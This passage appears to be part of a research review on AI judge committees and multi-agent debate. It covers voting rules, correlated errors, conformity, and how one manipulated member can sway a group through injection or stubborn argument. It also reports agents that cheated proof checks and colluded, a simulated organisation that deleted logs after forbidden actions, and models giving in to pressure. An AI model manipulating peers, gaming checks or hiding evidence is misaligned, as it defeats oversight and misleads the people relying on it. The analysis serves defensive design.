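A committee that approves or rejects proposals can let a bad one through or turn a good one away. Li and Hai measure the expected loss from requiring *k* approvals as

$$L_k = P(\text{fewer than } k \text{ approve} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\, P(\text{at least } k \text{ approve} \mid \text{bad})$$

The weight *κ* is the ratio of bad proposals to good ones, multiplied by the harm of approving a bad one relative to that of rejecting a good one. If bad and good proposals are equally common and a wrong approval does twice as much harm as a wrong rejection, *κ* is 2.

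For five independent members with 80% accuracy, a simple majority is best until *κ* reaches 4. Requiring four votes is then best until *κ* reaches 64, and requiring unanimity is best after that. The third committee in the table should require unanimity whenever *κ* exceeds 1, because its members disagree only when they are guessing, so a four-to-one vote carries no information. With *κ* at 2, an operator who assumed the members were independent would choose majority rule, which would give this committee a loss of 0.60, compared with 0.41 under unanimity.

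Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, solutions to arithmetic problems, short programs, and answers that might repeat popular misconceptions. They chose thresholds on half the items and tested them on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, with losses multiplied by 100. Choosing the threshold based on the losses from errors, but assuming independence, lowered the average to 52.50. Allowing for correlation lowered it further to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

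An operator who knows the costs but has no data on correlation can therefore get about four-fifths of the benefit. But these experiments had no manipulated members, and under a unanimity rule a single manipulated member could block any proposal. Requiring four votes out of five prevents this, but in the third committee, with everyone honest, it would raise the share of bad proposals approved from 1.25% to 7.5%.

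### Copies of one model

Copies of one model, which most debate designs use, tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. Five copies with a correlation of 0.95 are worth only 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five.

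Copies can vary more on other tasks. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted which version of a web page or product would win a test with real users, and 16 votes provided as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. The votes still made the predictions look more certain than they were, because judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the actual results.

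Filling a committee with copies of one model also helps an attacker. A hidden instruction that takes over one copy may take over every copy that reads it, and someone who tampers with the model controls every member. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on any given model and all five members read the hostile text. If the members are identical and always respond alike, the attack works on all five 10% of the time. If they are different models with unrelated weaknesses, it works on at least one of them 41% of the time but on three or more only 0.9% of the time. The mixed committee is more likely to contain a manipulated member but much less likely to have a manipulated majority. Real mixed committees probably fall between these extremes, because models trained on similar text may also share weaknesses.

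### Does mixing model families help?

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model-and-prompt combinations checked product information for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those rates, a committee of five is equivalent to 1.6 independent votes if its members share a family and 2.1 if they all come from different families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 votes, but it outperformed every individual judge, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

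Family made less difference in *Nine Judges*. On MNLI, correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between being in the same family and approving the same bad proposals. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, panels of two models did about as well as panels of one.

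A company name is therefore a poor guide to how a model will err. It is better to give the candidates questions with known answers and measure which ones get the same questions wrong. Family can also matter when the committee grades other models' work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a judge's family affected its verdicts in all four families tested.

Mixing models can also bring in weak members. If one model is right 90% of the time and the operator adds two that are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Both newcomers would need to be right at least 75% of the time for the committee to match the strong model alone. In the nine-judge panel, dropping any one of six members would have raised accuracy on MNLI. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) formed juries of three from the five best of 16 small models. Once accuracy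 was near 89%, voting added just 0.06%.

A weaker member can still be useful if it has information the others lack. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), four models of different sizes judged which of them should take on a task, and removing even the smallest judge made the choices less accurate and more expensive.

Turkmen and colleagues offer a way to choose models based on both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap. If errors were independent, picking the most accurate models would be optimal. Since they aren't, the method adds one model at a time, choosing whichever contributes the most new information about the right answer. With the same number of models, the method did better than picking the most accurate ones on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. However, it combines the votes using error patterns from past data, so a manipulated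 member that behaved well while the operator collected the data, and badly afterwards, could keep the influence it gained from that data.

For an operator worried about manipulation, the case for mixing suppliers is stronger than these accuracy results suggest, because no single company controls all the models in a jury drawn from five companies, even if those models make mostly the same unintended errors.

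### How jurors are drawn

When the pool of agents is large, somebody also has to choose which of them judge each case. Agents should not judge their own work, even if nobody is cheating. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, removing the scores that models gave each other did more harm than removing the scores they gave themselves. The smaller models appeared to overrate themselves and so won tasks that should have gone to others.

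The same precaution limits what a dishonest owner can do. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated ten agents belonging to three organisations, one of which cheated. The cheating organisation let its own agents carry out forbidden actions, deleted the evidence from its log and was set to confirm every false report. The forbidden actions went ahead, but the organisation's false rulings had no effect, because the rules never let it decide its own agents' cases and each honest organisation could examine reports against the other honest one. This depends on having two honest organisations, since two dishonest ones working together could have cleared each other's agents.

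Coalitions can also grow without a plan. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to get fraudulent proofs past the checks, and the platform automatically saved them in a library that the others consulted. 9% of the agents cheated outright, and another 5% joined in after first refusing. Some who joined later had noticed that nobody punished the cheats. Another 24% reported the cheating, and the remaining 62% never noticed it.

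Suppose an operator draws five jurors at random from these 100 agents to rule on a suspect proof, and that the 14 cheats protect each other while everyone else votes correctly. At least one cheat sits on the jury in 54% of draws, but cheats form a majority in only 1.9%. If there were 30 cheats, they would form a majority in 15.8% of draws. These figures understate the risk of a wrong verdict, since agents that never noticed the fraud might well approve the proof in good faith.

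The calculation also assumes that the coalition cannot influence the draw. If it can choose the jurors, 14 agents are more than enough to fill all five seats. With a permanent panel, an attacker knows in advance which members to target. Drawing jurors only after a case arrives removes that advantage, if someone outside the pool can check the draw. Where members have different owners, the operator can also limit each owner to two seats, so that no owner can win a majority vote with its own models, although two owners acting together still can.

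## Deciding whether members should talk before they vote

Discussion gives a manipulated member a chance to change other members' votes, but it also lets honest members correct each other, which no voting rule can do. Whether discussion is worth the risk depends on how much members learn from each other when none of them is manipulated, and on how much one manipulated member can change the others' votes.

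### What discussion can add

A majority vote fails whenever most members are wrong, even if one member has found the right answer. Suppose only A noticed that the tram line's cost table continues on a second page. If the members vote without talking, A loses four to one. If A can tell the others about the page first, they can read it and change their votes. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, make this case for discussion in panels that grade answers or check facts, where the correct judgment may start out as a minority view.

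However, members that have read the same messages no longer judge independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Discussion also takes a lot of computing, because members have to read each other's text in every round.

An apparent gain from discussion may also come from giving each model a second attempt. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once before giving their final answers. Both did better than they had alone in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of 7.05%. But in only 9 settings did both do better than models that had reflected on their own answers. When a larger model judged the exchange and made the decision, the pair beat self-reflection in 20 settings.

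### Why average belief can stay the same

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the benefit of voting separately from the benefit of discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven datasets. The researchers took a vote on these first answers, then let the copies discuss for two, three or five rounds and vote again. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time on average, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best form of discussion 73.8%. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

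For Qwen, one set of arithmetic problems accounts for the whole gap between voting and discussion. Voting scored 99.0% on those problems, and two rounds of discussion scored 76.0%. On the other six datasets, both methods scored about 73%. The result for Llama is more general, since on five of the seven datasets voting beat even the discussion design that did best on that dataset.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of how members form and change their beliefs:

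1. Each member has a score for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. A member with 4 points for "true" and 1 for "false" has a belief of 0.8 in "true".
2. The member picks its answer at random, with probabilities that match its beliefs on average. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, then draws an answer from those.) This imitates the way a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
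3. The member reads the others' answers along with its own, and adds one point to an answer's score each time it appears.
4. The next round starts from the new scores.

Suppose a member has *S* points in total and a belief of *p* in the right answer. It reads *m* answers from members whose average belief is *p̄*. Its expected new belief, meaning the average over many runs, is

$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{S\,p + m\,\bar{p}}{S+m}$$

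The symmetry assumption is that *p̄* equals *p*, meaning that the members a given member reads are, on average, as well informed as it is. The formula then reduces to *p*, so expected belief never changes however long the members talk, which makes the process a martingale. Copies of one model that all read each other satisfy the assumption because they start with the same beliefs and see the same answers.

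Suppose five members each start with 4 points for the truth and 1 against. On average, four of the five answers are right, which brings each member's scores to 8 and 2 and leaves belief in the truth at 0.8. Belief can change in a single run. For example, it rises to 0.9 if all five answer correctly and falls to 0.7 if only three do. Across many runs, these changes cancel out on average.

Discussion can still lower the committee's accuracy. A private vote of these five members is right 94.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% after one round of discussion and 91.2% after two. Once members have all read the same answers, a first round that happens to contain many wrong ones misleads them all at once, and the vote corrects fewer errors. This fits the arithmetic result for Qwen, where single copies were right 81.4% of the time and only the vote without discussion did much better.

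Choi and colleagues then looked for ways to make discussion favour correct answers. In one test, they froze a member's answer as soon as it was correct. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%, but an operator cannot use the method without already knowing the answers. A practical version lets members keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority. It raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the accuracy of a vote without discussion.

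### Assumptions under which discussion helps

Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their members do more than count answers. Each member considers several possible interpretations of the task, which the researchers call latent concepts. It then asks how likely each message would be if a given interpretation were correct. With *θ* for an interpretation, *x* for the task and *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>n</sub> for the messages, its new belief is

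$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

A revealing message can therefore count for much more than a vague one. The researchers assume that the true interpretation leads to correct answers more often than any other, that it makes the task itself more likely, and that no member rules it out from the start. They also assume that messages are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and that at least one first message fits the true interpretation best. They prove that, under these conditions, discussion is more likely to end in the right answer than a vote on the first answers.

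Several weak misleading messages can still outweigh one strong accurate message. Suppose two interpretations start out equally likely. A's message is ten times as likely under the true one, but the other four messages are each twice as likely under the false one. Together, those four favour the false interpretation by 16 to 1, which outweighs A's 10 to 1. A manipulated member can exploit this. If four honest messages each favour the true interpretation by 2 to 1, a single false message that looks 17 times as likely under the false interpretation outweighs all four. Hu and colleagues also accept that messages may not be independent when members copy each other or share strong biases.

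*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Choi's model but changes how members start and how they weigh answers. To diversify the starting answers, a program draws ten and selects five that include as many different ones as possible. With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. The members then update their beliefs as before, so the discussion itself is still neutral, but the right answer is available more often.

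The other change gives confident answers more weight. Each member rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and the others add points to that answer in proportion. Suppose four of five members give the right answer with a score of 8, while the fifth gives a wrong answer with a score of 5. The right answer then receives 32 of the 37 new points, or 86%, which raises a belief of 0.8 in that answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the truth rises over the rounds if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Because models tend to be overconfident, the researchers trained them to report more accurate scores and to use each other's scores.

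With both changes, committees beat a plain vote by about 2.5 percentage points on average across the eight reported test scores, for both Qwen and Llama. Ordinary discussion did worse than the vote, by 3.6 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama. Some of the improvement may come from training, which used four of the datasets, but committees also gained 2.6 points with Qwen and 6.2 with Llama on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions kept out of training. Diverse starting answers need no training, and on their own they beat the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

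Weighting votes by confidence is risky in a committee that may face an attacker, since a manipulated member can always report a 10. If four honest members each report a 6, the manipulated one supplies 10 of the 34 points, which gives it 29% of the weight instead of the 20% it would have if all votes counted equally.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that Choi and Hu describe different situations. They say discussion neither helps nor hurts when similar members all read each other's answers, but helps when one member has a clearly better answer. In their system, a leading model answers alone first, then consults other models one at a time only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest that it is unsure. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens (word fragments that models read and write)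 as a single model.

One proof shows that when a leader model consults other models in cases of doubt, the gain in accuracy is at least the product of three quantities: how often the leader is in doubt, how often a consulted model then has a correct answer, and how much seeing that answer improves the leader's accuracy. If these are 30%, 60% and 20 points, the gain is at least 3.6 points. However, the proof assumes that consultation does no harm when no consulted model has the right answer. A manipulated model would break that assumption by arguing for a wrong answer whenever the leader asks for help.

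### One member that never moves

Choi's symmetry assumption fails as soon as one member refuses to update. Suppose four honest members start with a belief of 0.8 in the truth, while a manipulated fifth stays at 0. In a private vote, the truth wins by four to one. Now let each honest member adopt the average belief of all five in every round. After one round, belief is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.8 + 0}{5} = 0.64$$

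Each further round multiplies it by 0.8, so it falls to 0.51 and then to 0.41. By the third round, all four honest members favour the false answer, and it wins by five votes to nil, although the manipulated member has only repeated its position and offered no evidence.

Repeated averaging of this kind is known as the DeGroot model. *Network disruption* (2020) describes an extension by Friedkin and Johnsen, in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and those of their neighbours. Let *a* be the weight that each honest member keeps on its first belief of 0.8. If its belief after *t* rounds is *x*<sub>t</sub>, the next one is

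$$x_{t+1} = 0.8a + (1-a)\,\frac{4x_t + 0}{5}$$

Belief stops changing when *x*<sub>t+1</sub> equals *x*<sub>t</sub>. Solving for that value gives

$$x^{*} = \frac{0.8a}{1 - 0.8(1-a)} = \frac{4a}{1+4a}$$

This is above one half only if 8*a* is greater than 1 + 4*a*, which means that *a* must exceed 0.25.

| Weight on first belief (*a*) | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | In the long run |
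|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A limit of two rounds would have saved the vote in every row, though only narrowly in the first. For a committee of *n* members with one manipulated, and honest members that start with belief *b*, the condition becomes

$$a > \frac{1}{1 + n(2b-1)}$$

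If honest members start at 0.8 (*b* = 0.8), a committee of three needs *a*, the weight members give their own first impression, to be above 0.36, while a committee of nine needs only 0.16. For a committee of five, a second manipulated member raises the requirement from 0.25 to 0.40. Hard questions are much more dangerous. If honest members start at 0.55, a committee of five needs *a* above 0.67, which means members must give their own first impression twice as much weight as the group's current view.

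The decline is slower in Choi's model. If each honest member starts with 4 points for the truth and 1 against, expected belief in the truth falls to 0.72, 0.67 and 0.64 over three rounds, and drops below one half only in the fourteenth. Members accumulate points in this model, so each new round of answers has less effect than the last. Belief falls in both models because a member that never changes its answer keeps pulling the average down.

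Real groups of language models seem to behave much like the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that it described opinion changes surprisingly accurately across several model families, although nobody had designed the groups to follow it. The paper then uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model to work out when one hostile member can take over a group's consensus. Samira Abedini, who studied such networks at CISPA, a German information security research centre, explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) that the hostile agent keeps arguing through the normal channels and does not need to change anyone's instructions. Its success depends on its stubbornness, its connections, and how willing the others are to change their minds.

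### Where models depart from averaging

Models usually give an answer with reasons rather than a number, so a single message can change a member's position completely. In the chess experiment with an impostor, the honest members usually either all accepted the impostor's move or all rejected it.

Models may also follow the most common answer instead of the average. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied committees of ten copies of the same model and found that members adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. The most confident member's message, which always came first, had extra influence.

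Following the majority can protect a committee or make its mistakes worse. If all four honest members of the tram committee start with "true", they see a clear majority for "true" and keep that answer, whatever E writes. But if they split two to two, E's vote makes "false" the majority answer. The two correct members may then switch, which would turn a three-to-two vote into a unanimous wrong decision, and the final count wouldn't show that the first vote was close.

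Models can also change their minds by rethinking a problem on their own. Zhu and colleagues note that the counting model leaves out this effect and the effect of message order. The weight a model gives its first belief is therefore best measured on the task at hand, since it may differ between an easy sum and a disputed legal question.

### Tests with and without a hostile member

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with models that are now several generations old. Three members answered a question in the first round, discussed it for two more, and settled it by majority vote. The researchers gave one member a wrong answer to defend and reminded it of its position every round. The table shows the change in the vote's accuracy, in percentage points, between the first round and the last.

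| Group | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medical exams | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

The hostile member voted for the wrong answer in both rounds, so these changes mostly reflect how the discussion affected the honest members. Agreement with the hostile member rose by 28 to 40 points in the GPT-3.5 groups but fell by 5 to 10 points in the GPT-4o groups, so talking sometimes helped the honest members even with a hostile member present.

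GPT-4o's 2.6-point gain on misconceptions became a 5-point loss when the hostile member could choose the most persuasive of several drafts. In the weaker groups, up to nine rounds of discussion did not help members recover once they had switched to the wrong answer. Adding members, up to six in total, raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount over the rounds. A warning that one member might be hostile helped most models, but not all.

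Later work gives some support to using larger groups as protection against manipulation. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that attacks through one manipulated member succeeded between 4% and 100% of the time in two-member groups, depending on which models were paired. The success rate generally declined as groups grew to as many as 101 members.

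Discussion can lower accuracy even when no member is hostile. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared votes by committees that had discussed for three rounds with votes by committees whose members had revised their own answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's.

| Task and model | After discussion | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% |
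| Hard arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard science and logic, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Hard science and logic, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Hard science and logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Revising alone did better than discussion in every comparison, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On arithmetic, Qwen did better when its members read reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than when they read each other's work on the same problem. The researchers cut each message to about 140 tokens, which may have put discussion at a disadvantage because it can remove the step that another member needs to check.

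Part of the explanation is how often members change right answers to wrong ones (harmful revisions) and wrong answers to right ones (beneficial revisions). With Qwen on science and logic, members abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Whether these revisions help overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If 70 members out of 100 are right, about 9 of them switch to a wrong answer, while fewer than 6 of the other 30 correct theirs. At these rates, the gains and losses balance when about 59% of members are right, so discussion helps a group that starts below that level and harms one that starts above it.

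Adding a member whose job is to disagree does not necessarily make decisions fairer, either. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) paired a judging model with a critic encouraged to reach a different verdict, and used the judge's last verdict as the result. The judge's biases grew sharply after the first exchange and stayed high in later rounds.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

Let *q* be the probability that the committee contains a manipulated member, *g* the accuracy that discussion adds when everyone is honest, and *l* the accuracy it removes when one member is manipulated. As a rough guide, discussion raises expected accuracy if (1 − *q*)*g* > *ql*, or equivalently if *q* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

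If discussion adds 2.5 points, as in the trained committees of Zhu and colleagues, but lowers the score by 25 points under attack, roughly as it did with GPT-3.5, it is worthwhile only if *q* is below 9%. With a loss of 6 points, the worst result for GPT-4o, the limit rises to 29%. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they illustrate the method and should not be used as thresholds. In the tests by Choi and Zhu, ordinary discussion among copies of one model usually added nothing over a vote. Where this holds, even a small risk of manipulation is a reason to vote without discussion.

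Committees whose members hold different documents may gain much more from discussion, because a private vote cannot combine what they know. The experiments behind these figures gave every member the same question and no private evidence. But discussion is an unreliable way to share facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, even groups with no malicious member lost more than half of the critical facts. When the documents are short enough, giving all of them to every member before a private vote avoids that loss and gives a manipulated member no chance to argue.

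## Measuring how readily a member gives way to argument

Discussion protects a committee only if honest members keep most of their right answers and give up most of their wrong ones. Models differ widely in this. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 openly available models against four peers that all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the steadiest model switched to that answer on 1.8% of the questions it had got right alone, and the least steady did so on 83.7%.

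### Harmful and beneficial revision

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measure overall, harmful (right-to-wrong) and beneficial (wrong-to-right) revision as follows, where *a*<sub>0</sub> is a model's first answer, *a*<sub>1</sub> its final answer and *t* the right one:

- Overall revision rate: $P(a_1 \neq a_0)$
- Harmful revision rate: $P(a_1 \neq t \mid a_0 = t)$
- Beneficial revision rate: $P(a_1 = t \mid a_0 \neq t)$

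The harmful rate counts only questions that the model first got right, and the beneficial rate counts only those it first got wrong. The overall rate mixes the two and adds changes from one wrong answer to another, so it is a poor measure of whether discussion helps. In one experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, read one-line answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. Mistral 7B changed 70.3% of its answers when all six peers were right and 68.5% when all six agreed on a wrong answer.

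Averaged over the four models, the rate of harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, while the rate of beneficial revision rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six were right. The starting rates come from groups in which three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Such groups already favour the right answer, which exaggerates the difference between the two increases. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, followed unanimous peers almost completely whether they were right or wrong, with a harmful rate of 95.5% and a beneficial rate of 98.2%.

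Five copies of GPT-4o that read each other's real answers showed the opposite tendency. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found that members moved from a wrong answer to a peer's right one in 33.1% of cases where a peer had it, and from a right answer to a peer's wrong one in 24.4%. Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the member's first answer. However, 49.2% of the wrong members that didn't change their answers on their own had no peer with the right answer. A manipulated member worsens this shortage because it takes the place of a member that might have had the right answer.

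### Asking again without peers

Models also change their answers when nobody contradicts them. Hao and colleagues took questions on which the five copies disagreed and had each copy answer again under three separate conditions. The copies changed their answers 37.0% of the time when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning. An operator who measured only the second rate might attribute all of those changes to peer influence.

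In 3,277 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of those cases (29.3%), it switched to one of the others' answers when it saw them. Of these switches, 295 were harmful, 349 were beneficial, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another.

The control has to use the same wording as the discussion. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The control also has to be run for each model, because the rate of change without peers ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

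A fair control should also give the lone model as much computation as the discussion uses. *Who Convinced Whom?* approximates this by giving each member the same number of turns without the others' messages, although reading those messages still takes some extra computation. Three rounds of debate among three copies of a small model produced unanimous wrong answers more often than this control, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers.

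### The same wrong answer without a speaker

When a model changes its answer after reading a peer's message, the cause could be the presence of a speaker or the answer in the message. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two in tests of six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They inserted a short block of text between a model's first and second answers. In the main test, the block repeated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone.

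| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six numbered people giving the wrong answer | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named peers giving the wrong answer in conversation | 66.8% |

Attributing the repeated text to ordinary speakers did not increase its effect. Most of what researchers call conformity in such experiments may therefore be a tendency to treat any asserted answer as evidence. The committee loses a correct vote whatever the cause, but the cause affects which defences can work. Removing names from messages, for example, would leave most of the effect in place. A manipulated member could also influence the others without addressing them, for example if a program copied the member's claim into a shared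 summary.

These rates are probably near the upper end of what a committee would see. To get these rates, the researchers pushed the wrong option that the model considered most likely, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. A randomly chosen wrong option still overturned 60.7% of right answers. Checking for low confidence would not have revealed the switches, since models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92.

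### Listeners matter more than speakers

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (October 2026), Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues tested seven openly available models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified short texts as positive or negative, or as sarcastic or literal, and answered yes-or-no questions that require common sense. The three datasets held 238,682 items in total.

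In each test, a listener and a speaker each gave an answer and a short explanation. If they disagreed, the listener read the speaker's response alongside its own and answered again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and measured how much more likely the listener became to give the speaker's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a listener had always answered "literal" and then switched to the speaker's answer, "sarcastic", in eight of ten repetitions, the score would be 0.8.

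Most scores were above 0.5. Average scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). Google's Gemma 27B was the easiest to sway in all three tasks, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.28 as a listener on the sarcasm task, although it was among the most persuasive speakers. A high score is not necessarily harmful, because it includes movement towards both right and wrong answers.

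*SycoEval-EM* (2026) found a similar pattern when simulated patients pressed 19 models for treatment that medical guidelines advise against. The models gave in at nearly the same rate to all five persuasion tactics (35.1% to 39.3%), and differences between the models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation. The pressure came from patients rather than fellow committee members, so the result supports the general pattern but not any particular rate.

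What the speaker writes still affects how readily a member gives way. Using 500 cases, Hao and colleagues presented three models with the same wrong answers in several forms.

| Form of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with plausible false reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

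The percentages show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving way, so the table overstates how easily it gives way compared with the other two models. But every model adopted the wrong answer more often, by at least 17 percentage points, when it came with a specific false argument than when it was stated alone. An attacker can therefore still improve its arguments even if an operator chooses models that give way less often.

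### Size, certainty and knowledge

In tests by Laustsen and colleagues, neither a model's size nor its certainty reliably predicted how well it resisted argument. When large and small models from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones at least as much as the large ones influenced them, but the small Qwen model had little effect on the large one. Models that answered more consistently on their own were, if anything, easier to sway, with a rank correlation of 0.61 across four models and three tasks.

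Consistency can reflect bias instead of knowledge. Gemma 27B gave 92% of the sarcasm texts the same label every time, although about half of them should have had the other. Hussain and Nielbo measured accuracy instead and found that more accurate models were harder to mislead. On MMLU, switching had a correlation of −0.64 with accuracy and 0.01 with model size. Across the test's 57 subjects, the correlation with accuracy was stronger, at −0.92.

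Size may matter more among very small models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The smallest model gave up 40.8% of its right answers, while none of the others gave up more than 16.9%. Above that size, a larger model can be easier to persuade than a smaller one. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found this with a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 9 billion.

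Telling a member to stand firm can also make it reject valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions that still required an immediate answer. The one that best protected right answers on MMLU raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted from right peers by 15.3 points. Asking models to work through the question first improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as mathematics where they could derive the answer, but improved neither in subjects that depend on recall.

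### What happens inside a member that gives way

A transcript is a poor record of why a member changed its mind, because the member may write its reasons after the change. *Who Convinced Whom?* made models answer as soon as they had read the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Of the answers that Qwen3.5 9B changed during debate, 65.4% had already changed at that point, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for a Llama model, and 48.5% and 12.6% for a Gemma model.

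A member can also state the group's answer while still computing a step that leads to its own answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" The middle step is "Spain", and the right answer is "Madrid". Scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". When a model gave in, Ni and Zou looked for the original middle step in its internal activity.

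The score is how often the original step ranked among the 100 words or word fragments the model was closest to producing, minus how often an unrelated place did. A score of 1 would mean that the original step always ranked there and the unrelated place never did. When the models gave in to three peers, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6 27B, 0.24 for a small Gemma model and 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the internal state of Qwen3.5 4B towards the original step restored its first answer in 41% of cases, while pushing it towards an unrelated place did so in 8%.

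This does not prove that the models privately believed their first answers, because they may work out "Spain" again each time they read the question. Consistent with this, the step was still detectable in all four models when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer. When copies of each model debated freely, votes inferred from their internal states were no more accurate than the votes they stated after one round.

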